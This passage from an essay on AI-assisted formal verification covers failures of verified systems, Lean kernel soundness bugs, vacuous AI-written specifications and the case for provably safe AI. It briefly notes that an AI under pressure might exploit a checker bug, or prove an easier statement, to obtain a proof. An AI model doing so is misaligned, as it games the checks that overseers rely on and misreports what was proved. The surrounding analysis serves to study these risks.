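However, these proofs are about the copies, and only tests connect the copies to CPython. If a copy differs from the C code on some input that nobody tried, a theorem about that input may be false of the real program. The second agent's review helps, but if both agents run on the same AI model, they may misread the C code in the same way. Anthropic's proofs avoid this problem by working directly on the machine code, though they still rely on the model of the processor being correct.

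Tolmach and Klaus (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Opus 5.5, in a couple of short prompts, to describe part of Anthropic's software in Lean, and received 16 proposed repairs for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real, but argue that a run like this doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because nobody has established that the description matches the code or that the theorems are the ones the code's users need.

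Sometimes a program can generate a trustworthy specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool for checking translations from Rocq to Lean, which takes any Rocq source code and produces the theorem that a valid translation must satisfy. The same idea could work whenever new code should behave just like old code, as when a programmer speeds up a function or rewrites a library in a safer language. It doesn't help when a program does something new or when the old code was wrong.

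### What is still expensive

Donaldson divides the difficulties that held back formal methods before AI into four problems of scale: the size of proofs, the limits of automatic algorithms, the work of building tools, and the challenge of assembling a team. AI has affected some of these much more than others.

Writing proofs has changed most. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) recalls spending whole days proving quite simple things, sometimes to discover after many hours that the goal was false. An agent can now do much of this work. Slides from June 2026 by the project behind the Lean proof assistant (Lean, 2026) quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's SymCrypt cryptographic library, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." SymCrypt's engineers keep adding optimisations for particular processors, and the proofs adapt to the rewritten code. If that continues,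 it greatly weakens the argument of DeMillo and his colleagues that proofs can't keep up with changing programs.

Long proofs still use a lot of computing power. Langley warns that a sufficiently complicated proof can make the checker consume vast amounts of memory. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a cryptographic library in C with a machine-checked security proof. One of the larger files took about 85 seconds to compile, a long wait for an agent that has to compile after every attempt. A tool that let the agent check single steps in seconds solved this. Memory was a harder problem, because often only one agent at a time could run Rocq on a machine with 64 GB.

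The developer also worries about upkeep. A change to the C code may require a new proof, and a change to the shared specification may require two. A team that depends on one company's AI to write these proofs could be unable to update them if the company withdrew the model or raised its price. *libshrincs* therefore argues that no cryptographic library in real use should rely on a particular proprietary model, and leaves open whether models that anyone can download are good enough. That question seems important for reactor and aircraft software, which may stay in service for decades.

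AI can supply the argument that an automatic tool would have had to find, but it has not removed the limits on algorithms: no tool can decide the correctness of every program, and the number of states still explodes as systems grow. To prove a loop safe, an agent writes the invariant and the steps, and the kernel only has to check them, without a solver searching for the proof. Langley had watched users of one solver-based language arrange their code around what the solver could handle. Proofs written out in full for Rocq or Lean largely avoid this, but tools such as Verus still depend on a solver, so instability may remain a problem there.

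The work of building tools has changed. Donaldson cites the makers of Coverity, a commercial bug-finding program, who first had to handle the many dialects of C that their customers' compilers accepted. Proofs about machine code avoid those dialects because one model of the processor works for programs in any compiled language. SymCrypt's team instead uses Aeneas, which translates ordinary Rust into Lean if the code uses only the part of Rust that the compiler can check for memory safety.

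Every such model or translator joins the trusted base, and making one complete takes effort. OpenNET notes that the Anthropic proofs leave out problems caused by concurrent threads, libraries loaded at run time, and hardware faults. The omission of threads is serious for this argument because a theorem about a single task responding to a single input would not have ruled out the Therac-25's race condition. Aria's success with Iris suggests that AI can write proofs about threads, but nobody has yet done this for compiled code on the scale of the 123 libraries.

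Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's. Donaldson's first proof in Lean suggests that this skill matters less now. He has since started Keystone, a project with colleagues at Imperial and at EPFL in Switzerland to build verified software for running large language models.

Writing specifications still takes expertise. Donaldson disagrees, from experience, with Anthony Hall's old argument that the mathematics of specification is easy enough for any practising engineer. Kleppmann also thinks writing a specification requires careful thought, though far less time than writing a proof by hand. He suggests that AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and he considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable. That may be true for most software, but where a failure could kill people, an engineer who can't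 read the specification directly has to trust the AI's account of it, which a proof checker can't verify.

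## Where verified software still fails

Even the most thorough proofs about software depend on things that nobody has proved. The Signal proofs, for instance, rest on 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. Premise 5 is that this unproved part is smaller, or easier to examine, than what tests leave uncovered. Verified programs that failed anyway are a good check on the premise because they show where the unproved part was wrong.

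Verified software can still fail for four reasons. The specification may omit something that matters, the model may misdescribe the machine or the network, the program may depend on unverified code, or the checker may accept a false proof because it is faulty or misused.

### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data, and the copies have to stay consistent even if a server crashes or a message is lost.

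| Where the fault was | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require servers to carry out each request only once |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi could lose data if a server crashed while saving |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's could approve any program at all |
| Protocols (the rules by which servers coordinate) | 0 | |

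The team found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. This is impressive because protocols are notoriously hard to get right and the team looked specifically for such bugs during more than eight months of work. They found 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems, but the counts are not directly comparable because the unverified systems had many more features and users.

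The faulty parts typically totalled a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. This supports premise 5, but also shows that a small trusted base can contain many faults if nobody examines it closely.

### Specifications that leave something out

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order:

```
for all positions i < j in the output:  output[i] ≤ output[j]
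```

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of elements that could be out of order. A verifier would correctly accept the program.

If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order and as long as the input, the program could return the right number of zeros. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules this out, but the program could still turn 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2. The specification has to require that each value appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. Even then, if the program sorts patients by age, the specification doesn't determine which of two 40-year-olds comes first.

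IronFleet's specification had a subtler gap in that it did not require servers to ignore duplicate requests. A client that gets no reply may repeat its request, so a server can receive "add one to the counter" twice. IronFleet's servers correctly ignored the duplicate, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they were proving. An engineer building on IronFleet could easily have assumed that the proof covered duplicates.

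AI can now produce verified programs faster than people can read their specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues used another team's published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for 164 small programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program finishes. The AI was following its instructions, which gave examples without postconditions. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting one figure for "verified" programs without saying what the verifier proved.

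One system links every program to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed tests that the system had not seen. Faulty tools or tests could explain some of these failures, but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause. Vempaty and colleagues give an example of a weak specification for finding the largest number in a list. It accepts any result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

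### A Wi-Fi protocol with a security proof

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point (the network's radio) to agree on a fresh key. The phone then numbers its packets and encrypts each one using the key and the packet's number. The encryption is safe only if the phone never uses the same number twice with the same key.

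Radio messages sometimes get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it receives no reply. A phone that received this message again would reinstall the same key and restart its numbering. An attacker who interfered with the exchange could therefore make the phone reuse numbers, which exposed its traffic. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described the attack in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

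Researchers had already proved that the key stays secret and that the phone and the access point can confirm each other's identity. Both results held during the attack, because the attacker neither learned the key from the exchange nor impersonated anyone. But the proofs did not model when the phone should install the key. Vanhoef (2017) said in a talk that researchers had proved the exchange and the encryption secure separately, but had not proved that the two were secure when combined.

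Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* argues that KRACK invalidated neither proof and that the omission was deliberate, since no security proof covers everything. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but Galois also admits that researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure", which can discourage others from examining the parts they left out.

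Vanhoef and Piessens proposed repairs, then found new attacks in 2018 that got around them. Other researchers later built a formal model that included the exchange, the packet numbers and the danger of reusing them. The model reproduced the attacks when the repairs were left out. With certain repairs included, the researchers could prove that no such attack was possible within the model. A proof could therefore rule out these attacks once somebody knew to include the danger in the model.

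Two of the faults in the distributed systems also came from a mismatch between model and reality. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, code generated from a verified function could run out of stack, a limited area of memory, and crash when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

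### Code outside the proof

lean-zip is a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Its main theorem is that if lean-zip compresses any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompresses the result, it returns the original data. De Moura explains that the size limit is a by-product of how the AI constructed the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it.

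The theorem would hold even for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, if the decompressor did the same. lean-zip also passed zlib's existing tests, which rules this out. But the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker could send lean-zip a file made in some other way.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip over a weekend. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know that anyone had verified the code, and asked the agent to find vulnerabilities. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and found two faults.

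One fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. When a program requests an array of n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum overflows, as the midpoint did in binary search, and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

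The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the reader requested that much memory without checking it against the actual size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the reader.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This matches Csmith's results on CompCert, where the wrong translations came from the unverified front end. But it is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because Lean's design already prevents most memory errors, even in unverified programs. A fuzzer that mainly detects crashes would also miss a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing.

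Verdi's data loss also came from code outside the proof. Each server periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so if the server crashed in between, it lost both.

### Checkers that accept false proofs

IronFleet's verifier depended on a solver that could not start, because a packaging mistake had combined a 64-bit version of the solver with 32-bit libraries. The program that managed the verification was supposed to report this, but it read only the first line of the verifier's output, which listed no errors, and missed the later message that the solver had crashed. It therefore approved every program, including ones that asserted something false.

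None of the tool faults that Fonseca and colleagues found was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. In July 2026, however, the kernel of Lean itself accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI assistance and exploited a fault in the kernel.

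*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to a missing check on certain definitions of new data types. A user could submit a nonsensical definition, derive a contradiction from it, and use the contradiction to prove any statement. Lean normally rejects such definitions before they reach the kernel, so the user would have to send one to the kernel directly. An honest user is unlikely to do this by accident, but an AI system under pressure to produce a proof might find this method.

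Independent checkers are the usual defence, but this disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. Although nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had omitted, the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The disproof exploited both bugs at once. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a formal report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed.

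In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. A deliberate search found these mistakes, so Paulson's remark may still hold for proofs published in good faith, but they show that a second checker can help.

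By October, Lean came with four additional proof checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which has been proved never to accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory the proof relies on is consistent. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still undermine this guarantee, so the developers made a Rust version, which uses a different compiler and runtime, and proved that it follows the same checking method. A false proof would now have to get past both. But de Moura says that the current way of running separate checkers does not scale to the developments of many millions of lines that AI now produces.

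A sound kernel does not help a user who relies on a misleading display. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean's blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even with a correct checker, an AI system can produce a worthless proof by proving the wrong statement. Jones (2026) warned safety engineers in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent.

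Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers who asked an AI model to translate the deliberately false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never true, and the theorem holds whatever its conclusion.

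A proof about a program guarantees nothing if its assumptions contradict each other. For example, if the precondition requires a list to be both empty and non-empty, no input satisfies it, so the proof holds whatever the program does. Rute (2025) warned Lean users about inconsistent assumptions of this kind, though he said attempts by AI to make a bad proof look believable had been rare so far.

People can guard against altered statements by reading them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but allow the numbers to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. People tend to discover that a statement is too strong when they fail to prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because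 it makes the proof easier.

Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. In October 2026, OpenAI released about 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard that a paper "came with Lean code" might have assumed so. Another company's proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement was right. Software engineers can rarely rely on such evidence, because leaving a requirement out of a specification usually makes the specification easier to prove.

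AI reviewers can only partly replace human reviewers. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications for Rust programs.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. No method can therefore work in every case, but people can still translate a particular statement carefully. The paper also shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not match the company's written proof. The mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but it means that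 the check does not show the written argument to be correct.

### Whether people can check what a proof assumes

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people can check a failed test much more easily than a proof's assumptions. A bug report identifies an input that makes the program go wrong, and anyone can run the program to confirm it. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, but a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the checker can invalidate that claim, and all three are hard for people to review.

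Keles is nevertheless very optimistic about formal verification, and objects mainly to the phrase "formally verified software". Keles would rather people state which properties of a program have been proved and what the proof assumes. When a proof took experts years, their reputations and peer review gave some assurance that the theorem was not trivial. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what such review can handle.

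Defenders of proof reply that its assumptions are few and explicit. De Moura argues that proving exposes wrong assumptions, because they lead to steps that nobody can prove. Engineers can then examine each assumption.

Keles is right about failed tests, but they are evidence against a program, and an engineer deciding whether to put a reactor's software into service needs evidence in its favour. Even a million passed tests are only as informative as their inputs and the oracle that judges their outputs. A failed proof, however, can sometimes reveal an input that breaks the program, and people can check that input as easily as any other bug report.

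De Moura's reply also has a weakness, because a proof makes its assumptions explicit but does not show what the model omits. The WPA2 proofs left out the installation of the key, so a reader who checked every line would have found no mistake. To notice the omission, the reader would have needed to know how real phones behave. Premise 5 is right that people can list the parts of a trusted base and study them one at a time, but they may still miss what a part leaves out.

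One remedy is to depend on fewer parts. Keles points to proofs about compiled code, like Anthropic's proofs for the fuzzed libraries. But these proofs still depend on models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, which Keles considers a "huge" remainder.

### Testing what a proof takes for granted

Engineers can test a specification much as they test a program, by giving it examples of right and wrong outputs and checking whether it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. One wrong output would be enough to expose the fault in the sorting specification. If the specification accepts an empty list as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2, it is missing a requirement.

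Developers can also test a specification by putting faults into the program and checking that the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a Dafny program and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may not cover what the missing code did. For three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a change that disabled duplicate handling and still passed verification. The team also exposed this gap by combining IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proving that a single request could move the counter to any value.

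Verification tools also need tests. A simple one is to give the verifier an incorrect program and check that the verifier rejects it, which would have exposed the fault in IronFleet's tools.

Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for the code that connects a verified program to its surroundings. These tests duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes and simulate operating system errors. They could be run on Verdi's connecting code without the verified part, which left far less behaviour to explore than testing the whole system would. The complete set of tests detects 13 of the 16 faults.

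They also point out that verified code can violate its intended specification only if a fault in the program coincides with a matching gap in the written specification or the verifier. This is good protection if the two mistakes are unrelated. But if one AI model writes both the program and the specification, both may contain the same misreading of the requirement. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that specification tests come from developers who did not write the specification, which seems even more important when an AI wrote it.

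Tests of the trusted base have the same limits as other tests. The toolkit misses three faults, including Verdi's stack overflow, which appears only when a server is more than half a million requests behind. If an aircraft's control system relied on a few hundred lines of unverified code, engineers would need as many failure-free hours to establish a very low failure rate for those lines as for a much larger program. They can avoid this amount of testing by making the unverified part simple enough to test every case, or by extending the proof to cover it, as Leroy did with part of CompCert's front end.

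## How far proof can reach AI models and the physical world

Every proof described so far is about a program that a person or an AI system wrote. A large language model's behaviour, however, comes mainly from its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on examples. Nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading the weights.

People who talk about proving an AI system safe can mean different things. They may mean that the software running the model is correct, or that the trained network has a stated property, such as giving the same answer when a picture changes slightly. The most ambitious claim is that the system will cause no harm in the world.

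### The software that runs a model

Keystone, the project Donaldson started with colleagues at Imperial and EPFL, is about serving software, which takes requests from many users, runs the model on graphics chips and sends back the answers. Donaldson regards this software as critical infrastructure because businesses and governments now depend on it every day. A fault could let one user stop the service for everybody, or reveal one user's conversation to another whose request is running on the same chip.

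The software that serves a language model has an unusually clean specification for such a large system. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Donaldson points out that the next token is a mathematical function of the weights and the tokens so far.

A program that followed this definition directly would be short but much too slow, so real serving software relies on several optimisations. Prefix caching saves the work done on the opening of one request and reuses it for later requests that begin the same way. Continuous batching runs many requests through the chip together and lets a new one join as soon as another finishes. Paged attention splits each conversation's stored data into blocks and puts them wherever there is room. Each optimisation makes it easier for a fault to mix up two users' data. Keystone aims to prove that the fast software refines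 the simple function, much as seL4's C code refines its abstract specification.

The specification will still have to account for computer rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 10^16, adding 1 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, but subtracting 10^16 first and then adding 1 gives 1. If batching changes the order, the specification needs a limit on how much the results may differ.

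Caching could also leak information through timing, which a specification that covers only the tokens would not rule out. If a response arrives unusually fast, an attacker might infer that someone else recently sent a request with the same opening.

The theorem would look roughly like this:

*For all weights and every sequence of tokens, the server returns the next token that the function gives.*

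The theorem holds for all weights, so it cannot be used to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If a developer trains one model to refuse to help people build weapons and another to help them, the theorem is true of both. The server would even violate its specification if it returned a harmless answer when the function gave a dangerous one.

Such a proof could still make safety tests more useful. Testers often run a model on different machines from the ones that serve the public, and their results apply to the public system only if both sets of machines compute the same function.

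Proving that serving software is correct is therefore ordinary software verification. Keystone has only recently begun, so there is no finished proof to judge. The number of tasks running at once will make the work hard, and Anthropic's proofs for the fuzzed libraries left out threads. But engineers know what they would have to prove, which is not true of most claims about AI safety.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

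A trained network can behave badly even when the software runs it perfectly. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After each pixel's value is changed by at most 0.0078, which a person would hardly notice, the network is more than 99% confident that the picture shows a race car.

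A neural-network verifier calculates limits on what the network can output for a whole region of inputs at once, such as all slightly altered versions of a picture. Testers can't try every version because there are far too many.

A tiny network is enough to show how. Suppose that two sensors measure the same thing, that their readings a and b lie between 0 and 1, and that the network outputs how much they disagree:

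```
h1 = max(0, a − b)
h2 = max(0, b − a)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The intermediate values h1 and h2 are the network's neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero, a very common design known as ReLU. The property to prove is that y is never more than 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and upper bound for each value through the network one layer at a time. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y, the sum of h1 and h2, lies between 0 and 2.

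This bound holds for every possible pair of readings, but it is too loose to prove the property. The real maximum is 1, but interval bounds treat h1 and h2 as if both could be 1 at once, when one of them is always zero. Kohli and colleagues describe methods of this general kind as sound but incomplete, which means that any property they prove is true, but they may fail to prove a true property.

Verifiers have two main remedies. One is to track how each neuron depends on the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So h1 is at most (a − b + 1)/2, and h2 is at most (b − a + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these, a and b cancel out, and the upper limit for y is exactly 1.

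The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. If a is at least b, then h2 is zero and y is at most 1. If b is larger, then h1 is zero and y is again at most 1. These cases cover every possibility, which proves the property.

Splitting takes much more computation as networks grow. Any neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative may need its own pair of cases, and 50 such neurons make about 10^15 combinations. Good verifiers avoid most of these because they stop dividing a case once a bound proves the property for it. A verifier can also split the input ranges. That works well for two sensors, but a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2^3072 regions.

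Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Interval bounds are quick to calculate, so training can reward a network for keeping them tight. Kohli and colleagues report that this lowered the provable error rate on two standard collections of small images. The provable error rate is the highest error rate that any attacker could cause with changes of the permitted size.

### The size of networks that verifiers now attempt

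Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe this year's, which had 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. These are some of them:

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Control a simple physical system | 275 | 6 |
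| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Detect possible aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classify pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classify pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify pictures | 138 million | 150,000 |

The parameters are the numbers set by training. The table lists the verification problems the competition organisers set, and the tools may have run out of time on many of them. The 18 problems for VGGNet16 had an average time limit of 20 minutes.

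Even a very small language model has a few billion parameters. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who developed a testing library that about a million programmers use, considers this far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The gap is still large. A model with three billion parameters is over 20 times the size of VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, and about 40,000 times the size of the competition's small ViT image classifiers.

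Proofs about networks are also harder to trust than proofs that Lean has checked. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If a tool reports that a property is false, they can check by running the network on the tool's counterexample. If it reports that the property is true, they accept the answer unless another tool refutes it. This year's second-placed tool, vibecheck, was built with Claude Code in two months. It may be very good, but anyone who relies on its answers has to trust its code.

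Some tools in the competition also give answers that are not proofs. SobolBox, for example, searches for the network's highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property is true if the ones it finds are acceptable. Its maker says this is unsound because the search could miss a worse output.

Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a computer that rounds. For an input very close to the limit, the verifier's result can therefore differ from the running network's, much as Bentley's proof of binary search did not hold on a computer whose integers overflowed. PyRAT, which came third, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that treating a model's numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. That seems too strong when a property holds by a wide margin, but it is a serious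 objection when the property only just holds.

For large models, an even bigger problem is finding a property worth proving. Most proofs about image classifiers show that the label stays the same for every small change to one particular image. They don't cover the next image the camera takes, and they don't show that the label is right, since a network that gave every image the same label would also pass.

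A verifier can sometimes cover every situation in which a small controller will operate, because five or six numbers describe each situation. A language model's inputs have no such compact description. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible requests of 1,000 tokens, and a small change in wording can change the correct answer. No one has written a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, either. One could prove that the probability of each token lies between 0 and 1, but this would not help predict what the model will write.

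Verification can now establish useful properties of small neural networks, but not yet the properties that matter most in large language models. Faster verifiers alone would not change this, because those properties have not been formally specified.

Developers can still search larger systems for their worst failures. Kohli and colleagues tested AI agents that, on average, navigated mazes as well as people did. By searching for difficult mazes instead of choosing them at random, they found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal. Their methods found some failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find.

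### The case for provably safe systems

Some researchers want proofs about how AI systems affect the world. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to formally verify that the DNA they produce is safe for humans. A machine would then reject any request for a dangerous virus, whether it came from a person or an AI.

Supporters of provably safe systems argue that the software, hardware and cryptography on which society depends will all need proofs, because attackers look for the rare inputs that tests miss. Skilled attackers have been scarce, but AI could make their abilities available to almost anyone.

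Supporters also expect AI to supply those proofs. Even an untrusted AI system could submit a design for a chip or a program with a proof that a trusted checker would accept or reject. They hope to apply the same approach to the chips that run AI, to set firm limits on an AI system's use of computing power and its ability to copy itself.

In 2024, supporters predicted that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that they were right. But an AI that is better at proving theorems helps only when someone can write down what needs to be proved.

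A related design, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's surroundings behave, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model.

One example is a controller for a water tank 100 cm deep. Under the world model's assumptions, each minute the pump adds at most 5 cm of water and users draw off between 1 and 2 cm. The safety specification is that the tank never overflows. The controller checks the level every minute and turns the pump on only if it is below 90 cm.

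The proof uses the invariant that the level is always below 94 cm. If the level is below 90 cm, it can rise by at most 4 cm in the next minute, so it stays below 94 cm. If it is 90 cm or more, the pump is off and the level falls. So if the level starts below 94 cm, the tank never overflows.

If the tank is outdoors and a storm adds 10 cm of water in a minute, the level could rise from just under 90 cm to almost 104, and the tank would overflow. The proof is still valid, but its world model left out the rain, much as the WPA2 proofs left out the installation of the key.

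If a neural network controlled the pump instead, the verifier would also have to bound the network's outputs. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, can analyse a network that steers a car and check whether the car keeps a safe distance over a set period. Searching for such a proof may be hopeless for larger systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests training an AI system to find a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles down, as the energy of a swinging pendulum does because of friction. It does much the same job as the variant in a proof that a loop ends. LSNC-ReLU, the competition's benchmark of this kind, has only 275 parameters, so doing this for a national power grid is still a long way off.

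### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this design doesn't solve the problem and "you've just moved it around a bit". People have to ask whether the world model is accurate enough instead of whether the AI system is safe, and that may be just as hard to answer. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

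This is a fair description of the design, but moving a problem can help. Anyone who looks at the tank's world model can see that it leaves out rain, and can add a maximum rainfall. The same gap would be much harder to find in a neural network's weights. The move helps only if people can list and measure what matters.

Critics think proofs can't cover most of the physical world, because biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set of rules that a proof could use. Supporters reply that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have good models of fluids, materials and circuits. Critics answer that engineers usually get those models from measurements, and that each model works only for a limited purpose. Someone who knew only the fundamental laws could not in practice work out how water freezes under high pressure.

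The dispute about fundamental physics matters less than it seems to, because the proof about the tank relies on an upper limit on how fast water can enter, not on quantum theory. An engineer can measure that rate and add a safety margin. Engineers can set such limits with confidence for many machines, but nobody knows what to measure to set one for the effect of a new piece of DNA on a human body. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the DNA proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

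Critics also doubt that anyone can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. In some physical systems, tiny errors grow fast. An error of one nanometre that doubles every second grows to about a metre in 30 seconds. A controller can often avoid this problem by measuring again and correcting itself, as the tank controller does every minute. But this doesn't help when the first action does irreversible harm, which is when people most want a proof.

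Defining harm to others is harder still, even in a world made only of software. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to another company's database, and they trigger an unknown fault there. Proving in advance that this can't happen would require an exact description of every computer the program might reach. A program forbidden to contact anything would avoid the problem, but it would be of little use. Proving that a program resists attack is much easier, because the proof only has to cover the program itself.

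Critics add that nobody has proved anything so ambitious. Chip designers deliberately reduce their problem to ones and zeros, yet they formally verify only small parts of their designs. The most encouraging precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, among them a helicopter that can carry a crew. This is impressive evidence about software inside a physical machine, but the proofs did not cover the weather or the pilot, and did not show that the helicopter couldn't crash.

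Another proposal is to use AI only to produce verified tools, without building systems that act for themselves. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI writing verified software, but doubts such software could replace general AI. He expects ordinary programs to do worse than trained networks at the tasks that suit networks best, so developers would keep using the networks. He also thinks a tool would soon become a system that acts for itself, because somebody could ask it which action to take next, carry out the answer automatically and repeat.

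Supporters concede some of this. They mainly aim to protect infrastructure from AI, and they do not promise a proof that a mind-like network will always behave well. They acknowledge that a hostile AI system might build its own equipment beyond the reach of verified infrastructure, and they expect the years before such infrastructure is widespread to be the most dangerous.

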